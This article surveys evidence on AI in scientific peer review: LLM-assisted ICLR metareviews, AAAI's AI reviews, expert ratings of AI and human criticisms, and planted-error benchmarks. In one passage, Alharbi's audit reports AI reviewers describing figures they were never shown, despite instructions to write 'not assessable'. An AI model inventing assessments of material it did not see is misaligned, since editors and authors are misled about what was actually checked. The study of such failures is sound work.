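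Area chairs, who sum up the reviews and recommend a decision in a metareview, also use models. By the same word-use method, up to 49% of the metareviews for ICLR 2025 were LLM-assisted. Among papers with the same average and spread of scores, those with an LLM-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The chairs are unlikely to have been copying a model's verdict. Given the reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o accepted 19%, while the chairs had accepted 47%. Chairs may instead use a model more often once they have decided to accept, because a rejection needs more argument than an acceptance, which is mostly summary.

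### AI feedback on human reviews

In the ICLR 2025 trial, the model commented on reviews but did not judge the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used five linked instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could send private comments on it. Most were requests to make a vague criticism more specific. Others pointed to a passage in the paper that already answered the reviewer's question, or flagged a rude remark. The researchers designed the system not to propose new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

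In a randomized experiment, about half of 44,831 reviews were selected to receive feedback from a language model. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback prompted about one reviewer in six to revise. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Authors' replies were 6% longer for reviews selected for feedback than for those in the control group.

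Scores changed little, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. Of papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others. That difference was not significant either, but the group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a small effect is possible. The figures also include reviewers who ignored the feedback or never received any, so they understate its effect when a reviewer acts on it. The system was meant to make criticism clearer, so a large change in acceptance would have been surprising.

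### Newer models give harsher verdicts

The ICLR studies cover reviews from 2023 and 2024, and reviewers now have newer models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested how much the model version matters by running twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the conference decided on them. Each model filled in the official review form, which uses a scale of 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as favouring acceptance.

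Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10% of the same papers, moving 95 from accept to reject and none the other way. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. Human reviewers were in between on a smaller sample of 24 papers, with 31% of their reviews favouring acceptance. Running the same version twice on that sample changed at most five verdicts, so chance explains little of the difference between versions.

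Telling the models the acceptance rate didn't help. When Guo's prompt gave the rate as about 30%, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%. The two versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. When Guo had them estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, their estimates for 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73.

Guo then looked for the cause of the gap by removing the scores from each version's written critiques and having both versions rate all of them. Over 79 papers, replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the share of favourable verdicts by an average of 35 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as an outside judge, produced the same drop. After Guo rewrote both sets of critiques in neutral wording, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed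 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. So Opus 5.5 was harsher largely because it listed more problems.

A fixed cutoff on an AI reviewer's score is therefore valid only for the model version it was set on. A rule flagging papers that score below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5. The leniency of LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 may also have disappeared or reversed among reviewers who consult the newest models, although reviewers choose their own scores and Guo tested the models without a person involved.

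Tests on old papers would not settle this, because models may have memorized the outcome. Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author of 27 already-decided ICLR papers from their titles alone. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting all 11 decided papers that it reported recognizing, when about five would have been expected. Guo therefore registered the remaining tests in advance, and will run them once ICLR announces its 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026. They will test whether the models' rankings predict acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's score does, and whether the older and newer versions do so equally well.

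## How AI-written reviews compare with human ones

In 2026, three research teams compared the quality of the criticism in AI-written and human reviews, which scores and acceptance rates don't show. At AAAI, authors rated the reviews they had received, and reviewers rated the ones they had worked alongside. For a set of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, scientists from the same subfield checked each criticism separately. At Harvard, a second language model did most of the judging, and three former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews came out ahead each time, by margins that ranged from modest to almost total. Part of that variation seems to come from who was judging and how well they knew the paper.

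### Ratings from authors and reviewers at AAAI

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system that wrote the 22,977 official AI reviews for AAAI's 2026 conference. It took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, with credits that OpenAI donated. The system took a leading language model of 2025 through five stages, each with its own instructions and with the results of the earlier stages in view:

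1. Story: whether the paper defines its problem well.
2. Presentation: whether it is clear and readable.
3. Evaluations: whether the experiments are sufficient to support the claims. The model could run Python code here.
4. Correctness: whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with Python available.
5. Significance: how the work relates to earlier research, with a web search limited to published work at relevant venues.

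The model then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and statements that contradicted the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected the serious cases. The full system caught 64% of the errors planted in papers, against 43% for a single prompt.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors, reviewers and chairs, who knew which review was the AI's, could rate both kinds by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggestions on presentation (0.54), suggestions on research design (0.49) and thoroughness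 (0.48). They scored worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

Among the reviewers and chairs who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed things a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Authors were split on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, and nitpicking and excessive length were also among the top five. The most common praise was for criticism that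 came with concrete advice on revising.

The survey was large but covered few of the papers. Authors submitted 575 ratings of AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers, and people with strong feelings about AI reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Authors also supplied a much larger share of the ratings of human reviews (2,500 of 3,825) than of AI reviews (575 of 2,009). If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews of their own papers, pooling all the ratings makes human reviews look worse than they are. That can't fully explain the preference for AI reviews, because authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did. The respondents also work in AI, and most expected the reviews to be useful before they saw them. The survey is good evidence that many people at an AI conference found these reviews helpful, but weaker evidence about whether the criticisms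 were right.

### Experts check each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists from the physical, biological and health sciences and matched them to 82 papers in their own subfields. The scientists individually rated 2,960 criticisms from the published first-round human reviews and from reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. This took 469 hours, or a little over four hours for each assessment of a paper.

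The models read the same version of the manuscript as the human reviewers, along with its supplementary files and code. They could search the web, but not the publisher's site, where they might have found the finished paper or its reviews. Each model wrote up to five criticisms, with supporting quotations.

The experts applied three criteria in order. A criticism was *correct* if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated only correct criticisms for *significance*: 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if the problem was marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left the criticism out. If a criticism scored 1 or 2, they judged whether the reviewer had given *sufficient evidence* for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence.

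| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2 scored about 12 points higher than that reviewer on the combined measure (95% interval 3 to 20). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated reviewer, and all three scored well above the lowest-rated one.

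These shares don't show how many criticisms each reviewer wrote. The top-rated humans had 544 fully positive criticisms out of 1,139, and GPT-5.2 had 259 out of 442. So an author got about twice as many fully positive criticisms from the top-rated human reviewer, along with about three times as many weaker ones. Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the models, but it could also have helped them, since a reviewer with room for only five points will drop the weakest. When a later model, GPT-5.4, could write up to fifteen criticisms, it wrote twice as many as under the limit of five, and the fully positive share stayed at about 95%. This is some evidence that the limit didn't raise the models' share, but a language model did the rating in that test.

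In their overall verdicts, the experts judged GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' in 30% and 32%. This is less favorable to GPT-5.2 than the 60.0% to 48.2% result, because the experts preferred the best human review about half the time. But the top-rated human was the best of up to three. Another human reviewer of ordinary ability would beat the best of three only about a quarter of the time, ties aside, so GPT-5.2 did much better than such a reviewer would have. The experts knew which reviews came from models when they gave these verdicts, which could have biased them in either direction.

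A second expert rated 908 of the criticisms. The two experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but about 80% agreement would be expected by chance because they rated most criticisms correct. They agreed on the three levels of significance only 59.9% of the time. A fully positive rating requires the top level of significance, so it depends partly on a judgement about which experts in the same subfield often disagree.

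### Recurring weaknesses

Kim and colleagues also sorted 260 of the experts' written comments into 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews. The most common, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details internal and that nobody expects authors to release them. The next most common weakness, with 46 comments, was harshness, including demands for work beyond the paper's scope.

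Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers criticising a paper for omitting something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction over several lines and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' limited memory, saying that a model summarises a paper's files and loses details when they exceed what it can hold. The other frequent complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28) and that their reviews were vague or verbose (24).

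The experts also praised the models, mostly for laborious checking. They credited them with statistical and methodological rigour in 45 comments and with reading the submitted code in 28. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's central formula with its algorithm and code, and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had run. The expert on that paper was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long. About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review, and the experts rated 82% of those correct.

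The AAAI respondents similarly described a reviewer that is thorough and technically useful but makes too much of small problems. The two studies covered different fields and used different models, so the pattern is probably not specific to one system.

### Claude against paid experts

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so a model might outperform them without being very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used a stronger comparison group: reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The reviewers don't know who wrote the draft, must read all of it and write at least a page and a half, and know that good work may earn them another paid assignment. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the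 review they received as high or very high.

The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, mostly in the social sciences. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had only the manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and searched the web about 12 times per review.

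OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the main judge. It first decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables, applied to the manuscript, then compared the two reviews overall and in each of those areas. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each, and they chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 70% and 95%.

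King and Worthington give two reasons why an AI judge might favour AI reviews. Models can prefer text that other models wrote, and overall quality scores can be too generous to reviews that are fluent but generic or have little basis in the manuscript. They took several precautions:

- The judge and the reviewer came from different companies.
- They wrote the tuned prompt before any judging and did not adjust it to the judge's scores or include the judging criteria.
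- They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and had GPT-5.5 judge again. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and that they also kept it when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length.
- They repeated the comparison with the full manuscript in front of the judge. The AI review still won at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.
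- They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. In the matched condition, 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%).

These checks deal well with a preference for AI wording, but less well with the possibility that two models give weight to the same kinds of problems. If GPT-5.5 would have raised the same points as Claude, it may rate Claude's review higher regardless of style, and rewriting the human review would not change that. The bioinformatician Heng Li makes this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), a blog post that cites Baumann and colleagues.

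An AI judge's ratings can differ widely from those of experts. For a benchmark, Kim and colleagues had a language model apply the experts' three criteria to reviews that the same three AI reviewers wrote of 78 papers. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the experts had rated 60.0% that way. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 75.5% and 53.1%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they were 53.4% and 50.2%. The three models ranked in the same order, but the AI judge rated two of them much higher than the experts did. This doesn't prove that AI judges favour models over people, since they may rate human criticisms too highly as well. It does make GPT-5.5's near-unanimous verdict a poor guide to the size of Claude's lead.

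The editors' verdicts matter more for that reason, but the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell which review looked more useful, but could not easily tell whether its criticisms were right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also relays the objection that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics, although he credits the study with careful work and many robustness checks. He relays another objection, that a language model made up the categories for the comparison. Dolan describes the categories as rapidPeer's own and says the model chose only which ones applied. The overall ranking did not depend on the categories in either case.

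In King and Worthington's Harvard study, AI reviews had about a third of the human error rate, whereas the subfield experts in Kim and colleagues' study found all three models less accurate than the top-rated human. King and Worthington's model, Claude Opus 4.8, is newer than the ones Kim and colleagues tested and may make fewer mistakes. The two teams also counted errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. This would include errors such as overlooking an equation, but not demands for something nobody in the field would expect, which were the most common weakness in Kim and colleagues' Nature-family study.

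King and Worthington say that they did not measure how much the reviews improved the papers after revision, or how switching to AI reviewing would affect a field. They did not study editors' decisions either, and they say that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the study compares only advice to authors, which is half of what a journal reviewer provides. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, but a result in favour of AI does not obviously benefit the service.

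### Smaller studies that disagree

Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. In a 2026 study, Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. The human reviewers made more detailed and more varied points. According to *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on how well models evaluate research, the AI reviews also paid less attention to interpretation and originality. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

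King and Worthington report that two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews a model had written. Reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria. Pichappan and Pichappan got the opposite result in *Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?*, which covers 62 manuscripts from a computing book series. Five experts rated the human reviews at 3.98 on average and the AI reviews at 3.15. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

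Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Pichappan and Pichappan included ChatGPT 3.5, which was years out of date by 2026, so their average is weak evidence about newer models. The studies also measured different things. The *BMJ Open* study examined which points the reviewers raised, while the cardiology editors scored the quality of each review. A review that raises a narrow range of points can still be clear, well organised and useful, so both results could hold for the same set of reviews. The cardiology study used two editors and 40 manuscripts, so its result could also reflect the editors' tastes.

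### Whether raters reward length and fluency

There is good reason to suspect that people simply like long, fluent reviews, which models produce easily. In the NeurIPS experiment on padding, adding copied abstracts and repeated instructions to a review raised its ratings. Kim and colleagues' results on human reviews may reflect the same preference. The reviewers whom the experts named best had made 37% more criticisms than those they named worst, although more criticisms can also be more helpful.

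Length doesn't explain the results of the Nature-family study. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and the experts rated every criticism separately, so a review could not earn a higher share of good ratings just by being long. Fluency is harder to rule out, because each AI criticism was neatly laid out with quotations and commentary, which may have raised the evidence scores. But if polish had impressed the experts in general, it should have raised the correctness scores too, and the models scored lower on correctness than the top-rated human.

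Raters elsewhere also judged style separately from substance. AAAI respondents praised the AI reviews for thoroughness but criticized them for nitpicking and errors. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors preferred AI reviews on clarity and politeness and human reviews on the other criteria. That split is hard to explain if fluent writing inflates every rating.

The objection applies most strongly to the editors' 26 out of 30, because the editors had not read the manuscripts whose reviews they compared. King and Worthington's tests with reviews of similar length and with restyled human reviews address part of it, but GPT-5.5 judged those tests. Nobody has yet asked subfield experts who have read the papers to compare Opus 4.8's reviews with the paid ones blind. Length and fluency therefore probably explain some of the AI reviews' advantage, but probably not GPT-5.2's lead over the best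 human reviewers.

Even an accurate rating of a review does not measure the work of responding to it. Journals generally expect authors to reply to every point, and Li, who has seen an AI review with more than 30 bullet points, argues that no study has tested AI reviews under that condition. AAAI did not require authors to answer its AI reviews point by point. Li acknowledges that authors might prefer whichever review takes less work to answer, but thinks a long review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse. The burden may be growing, since the newer Claude model in Guo's test listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper as the older one.

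## Which errors AI reviewers find and which they miss

The scientists who rated reviews of Nature-family papers could say whether each criticism was right, but not how many problems the reviewers had missed, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real paper. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers plant an error in a real paper by changing a number, a step in a proof or a sentence about the method, then give the altered copy to reviewers who don't know about the change.

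*Recall* is the share of planted errors that a reviewer catches, and *precision* is the share of its criticisms that are right. Suppose a researcher plants 10 errors and a reviewer makes 20 criticisms, 6 of which match planted errors. Recall is 60%, but precision is unknown, because the other 14 criticisms could be false alarms or real problems already in the paper. An expert has to check them, or run the reviewer on a copy without planted errors and check everything it flags. This takes time, so there is much more evidence on recall than on precision.

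### How many planted errors people catch

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% each time. They most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers had received training, which helped only slightly. Cochrane reached a similar conclusion after reviewing ten studies of reviewer training.

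Counts like these understate what human reviewers notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar *BMJ* test described listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. The reviewer would score badly on recall despite making the right decision.

The computer scientist Nihar Shah and his team planted one error in each of three conference papers and tested whether GPT-4 and human reviewers from machine learning would catch them. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah, gives the results for the paper with the most blatant error. Of 79 human reviewers, 54 did not comment on the flawed part, 19 called it sound and one said it looked "really fishy". The report does not account for the other five. GPT-4 caught this error on every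 run, but caught a less obvious one only when the researchers pointed it to the right part of the paper.

Conference reviewers also miss errors that take little expertise to find. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 made-up citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each reviewed by three to five people. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". The count doesn't give a detection rate, since reviewers may have caught fake citations in papers that were never published, but it suggests that most reviewers don't routinely check references.

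### The errors that every system missed

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models quickly reached the maximum score on the first version of the test, so Litvak made the errors subtler, in some cases by deleting text instead of changing it. The test covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026 and used a language model to judge which comments matched a planted error.

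| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All eleven systems pooled | 93 | 3,641 | – |

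All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions.

The deleted statement matters because researchers who measure many things can get a significant result by chance. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a researcher tests it on five unrelated outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the paper reports only that outcome, readers will think the risk of a false result was 5%. A statement that the paper reports every measure rules this out, if it is true.

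The rest of the paper still makes sense without the deleted statement. If Litvak had instead changed the sample size in the abstract, a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the abstract with the methods section. To notice the deletion, a reviewer has to know what a psychology paper should disclose and check for it. Litvak points to a related test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document even when they had the original to compare it with.

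It is unclear whether people would have done better. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but no human reviewers took the test. A missing disclosure is also a weaker kind of error than a wrong number, since a study can be sound without the disclosure. A checklist might help, because the reviewer would look for a particular statement instead of having to notice that something is missing. Cochrane concluded that reminding human reviewers to use reporting checklists probably has little or no effect on how completely authors report their studies. Software, however, can make a model go through every item.

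### Pooling several models

In Litvak's results, combining different models also caught more errors than using one. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, all the general-purpose models together caught 91, and the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar gain with papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. The best of the reviewing systems they tested was OpenAIReview, which comes from a research lab in Chicago, not from OpenAI. It has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can spot conflicts between distant sections. With GPT-5.5 it caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers. Pooling its results across six models raised this to 83.3%.

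The models still miss many of the same errors. All nine general-purpose configurations that Litvak lists missed the same 9 of the 100. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance of all nine missing a given error would have been about 1 in 2,000. Adding more models of the same kind is therefore unlikely to catch those 9.

Pooling also produces far more comments to read. Litvak's eleven systems made 364 comments per paper, including duplicates, and caught about nine planted errors per paper. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, illustrate the problem with a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, a person has to read about 100 issues to find one that matters. To avoid this, their Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper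 into segments, gives the harder ones more computing time, and has a final model merge the reports and check them with a web search.

### Error types and false alarms

Litvak and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision on their altered papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did run reviewers on clean copies. They used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. Into each paper they planted up to 12 errors, spread over three copies, for a total of 357. There were four types of error at three levels of severity:

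- *Citations*: from a slightly misquoted value to a claim that a cited paper concluded the opposite of what it did.
- *Numbers*: from a small mismatch between the abstract and the text to percentages that add up to more than 100.
- *Mathematics*: from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense.
- *General*: from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

The researchers tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which uses tools to check claims. It downloads the cited papers and has a model compare them with the manuscript's descriptions of them. It checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with Python code. Anyone can rerun those calculations, which isn't possible when a model simply declares an equation wrong.

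Here are the detection rates of the strongest systems, in percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also run code and download papers but did not have to. Claude Code and GPT-5.5 received long instructions based on Skepthical's.

| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
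| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| **Machine learning** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |

Detection generally rose with severity, but these three systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch. Skepthical did much better on them because it always reads the cited papers, while Claude Code never downloaded one in its astrophysics runs. Reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no advantage in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already know that literature well enough to recognise many false claims about it. About a third of the machine-learning citation errors could be caught with only general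 knowledge of the field, such as who invented a famous method, compared with fewer than a tenth in astrophysics.

Skepthical's overall lead is less impressive than it looks in the table. GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the instructions caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors, within two percentage points of Skepthical on both. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which could explain part of its lead.

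On the clean copies, most systems had a low false alarm rate, meaning the share of their flags that were clearly false. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for all but two small, specialised models. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The rate was higher, at 11.5% to 22.7%, for the three general-purpose models that reviewed machine-learning papers in a single pass with the long instructions. A higher rate doesn't always mean more false alarms. The long instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but its rate rose because they also cut its total flags from 131 to 69.

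Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the main systems, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general flags. GPT-5.5's 91.1% on mathematical errors in machine learning therefore needs some caution, because models are usually wrong when they claim to have found a mathematical error in a clean paper from that field.

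These rates could be too low because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only flags that stated a definite problem, and did not count ambiguous verdicts as false. Language models and software made the judgements, and the only human check covered detection in one paper. Clean copies can also contain errors, so some flags on them should be right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers.

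User votes suggest that false alarms are a common complaint about AI reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and let users vote on its comments. Users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. A language model classified 109 of the disapproved comments as false alarms, 49 as nitpicking and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the rates across all comments could be quite different.

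Google gave authors its tool, then running on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, before the submission deadlines for ICML 2026 and STOC 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. More than 90% of the authors who answered a survey called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC said it was mostly or entirely factual. One of the most common complaints was that the tool wrongly declared a proof incorrect, which fits the results for mathematics flags. The tool also found a gap in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix for 35.4% of the ICML respondents and 11.6% of those at STOC.

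Some false alarms come from misreading the paper. In a few cases, the scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer had misquoted the paper and then criticised the misquotation.

### Reviews of figures that the models never saw

AI reviewers sometimes describe figures they were not given. In an August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, sometimes with the figures and sometimes with only the text. The review form had a field for criticising a figure or table, and the instructions told the models to write "not assessable" if they had no figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway. A paper's text usually says what its figures show, so a model can write a plausible comment without seeing them, and an editor could not tell from the review.

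Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, after checking that each was detectable from the rest of the paper. When simply asked for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, claims and figures raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

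When the models were given the figures, they became worse at finding errors and scored the papers higher. Neither could reliably check a claim about a figure against the figure itself, although only nine of the errors were detectable from a figure alone. Alharbi concludes that current models are unsuitable as scorers, screeners or figure checkers. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because both were older models with freely downloadable weights, and neither was close to the best available in 2026.

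### Why some tests find 20% and others 70%

AI reviewers also missed most of the planted errors in two other tests. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to review papers by keeping a log of which claims it had checked. The model caught 27% of the planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in ICML 2025 papers, each designed to invalidate a main claim. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them. Results were better in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Its system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in the papers' main claims.

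| Test | Planted errors | Reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Contradictions in ICLR papers | Two older open models | 12% (22% with an instruction to check) |
| Fang and colleagues | Logical errors | Small trained model | 27% |
| Xi and colleagues | Errors that invalidate a main claim | GPT-5 | 19% with three guesses, 39% with ten |
| Teo and colleagues | Contradictions in main claims | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | over 70% |
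| Litvak | Errors in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in eight fields | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Errors in two fields | GPT-5.5 with long instructions | 61% and 81% |

These tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but several of them varied one thing at a time.

The number of errors caught depends most on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Newer models may do better than any in the table, since the newer Claude model in Guo's test listed more weaknesses than the older one.

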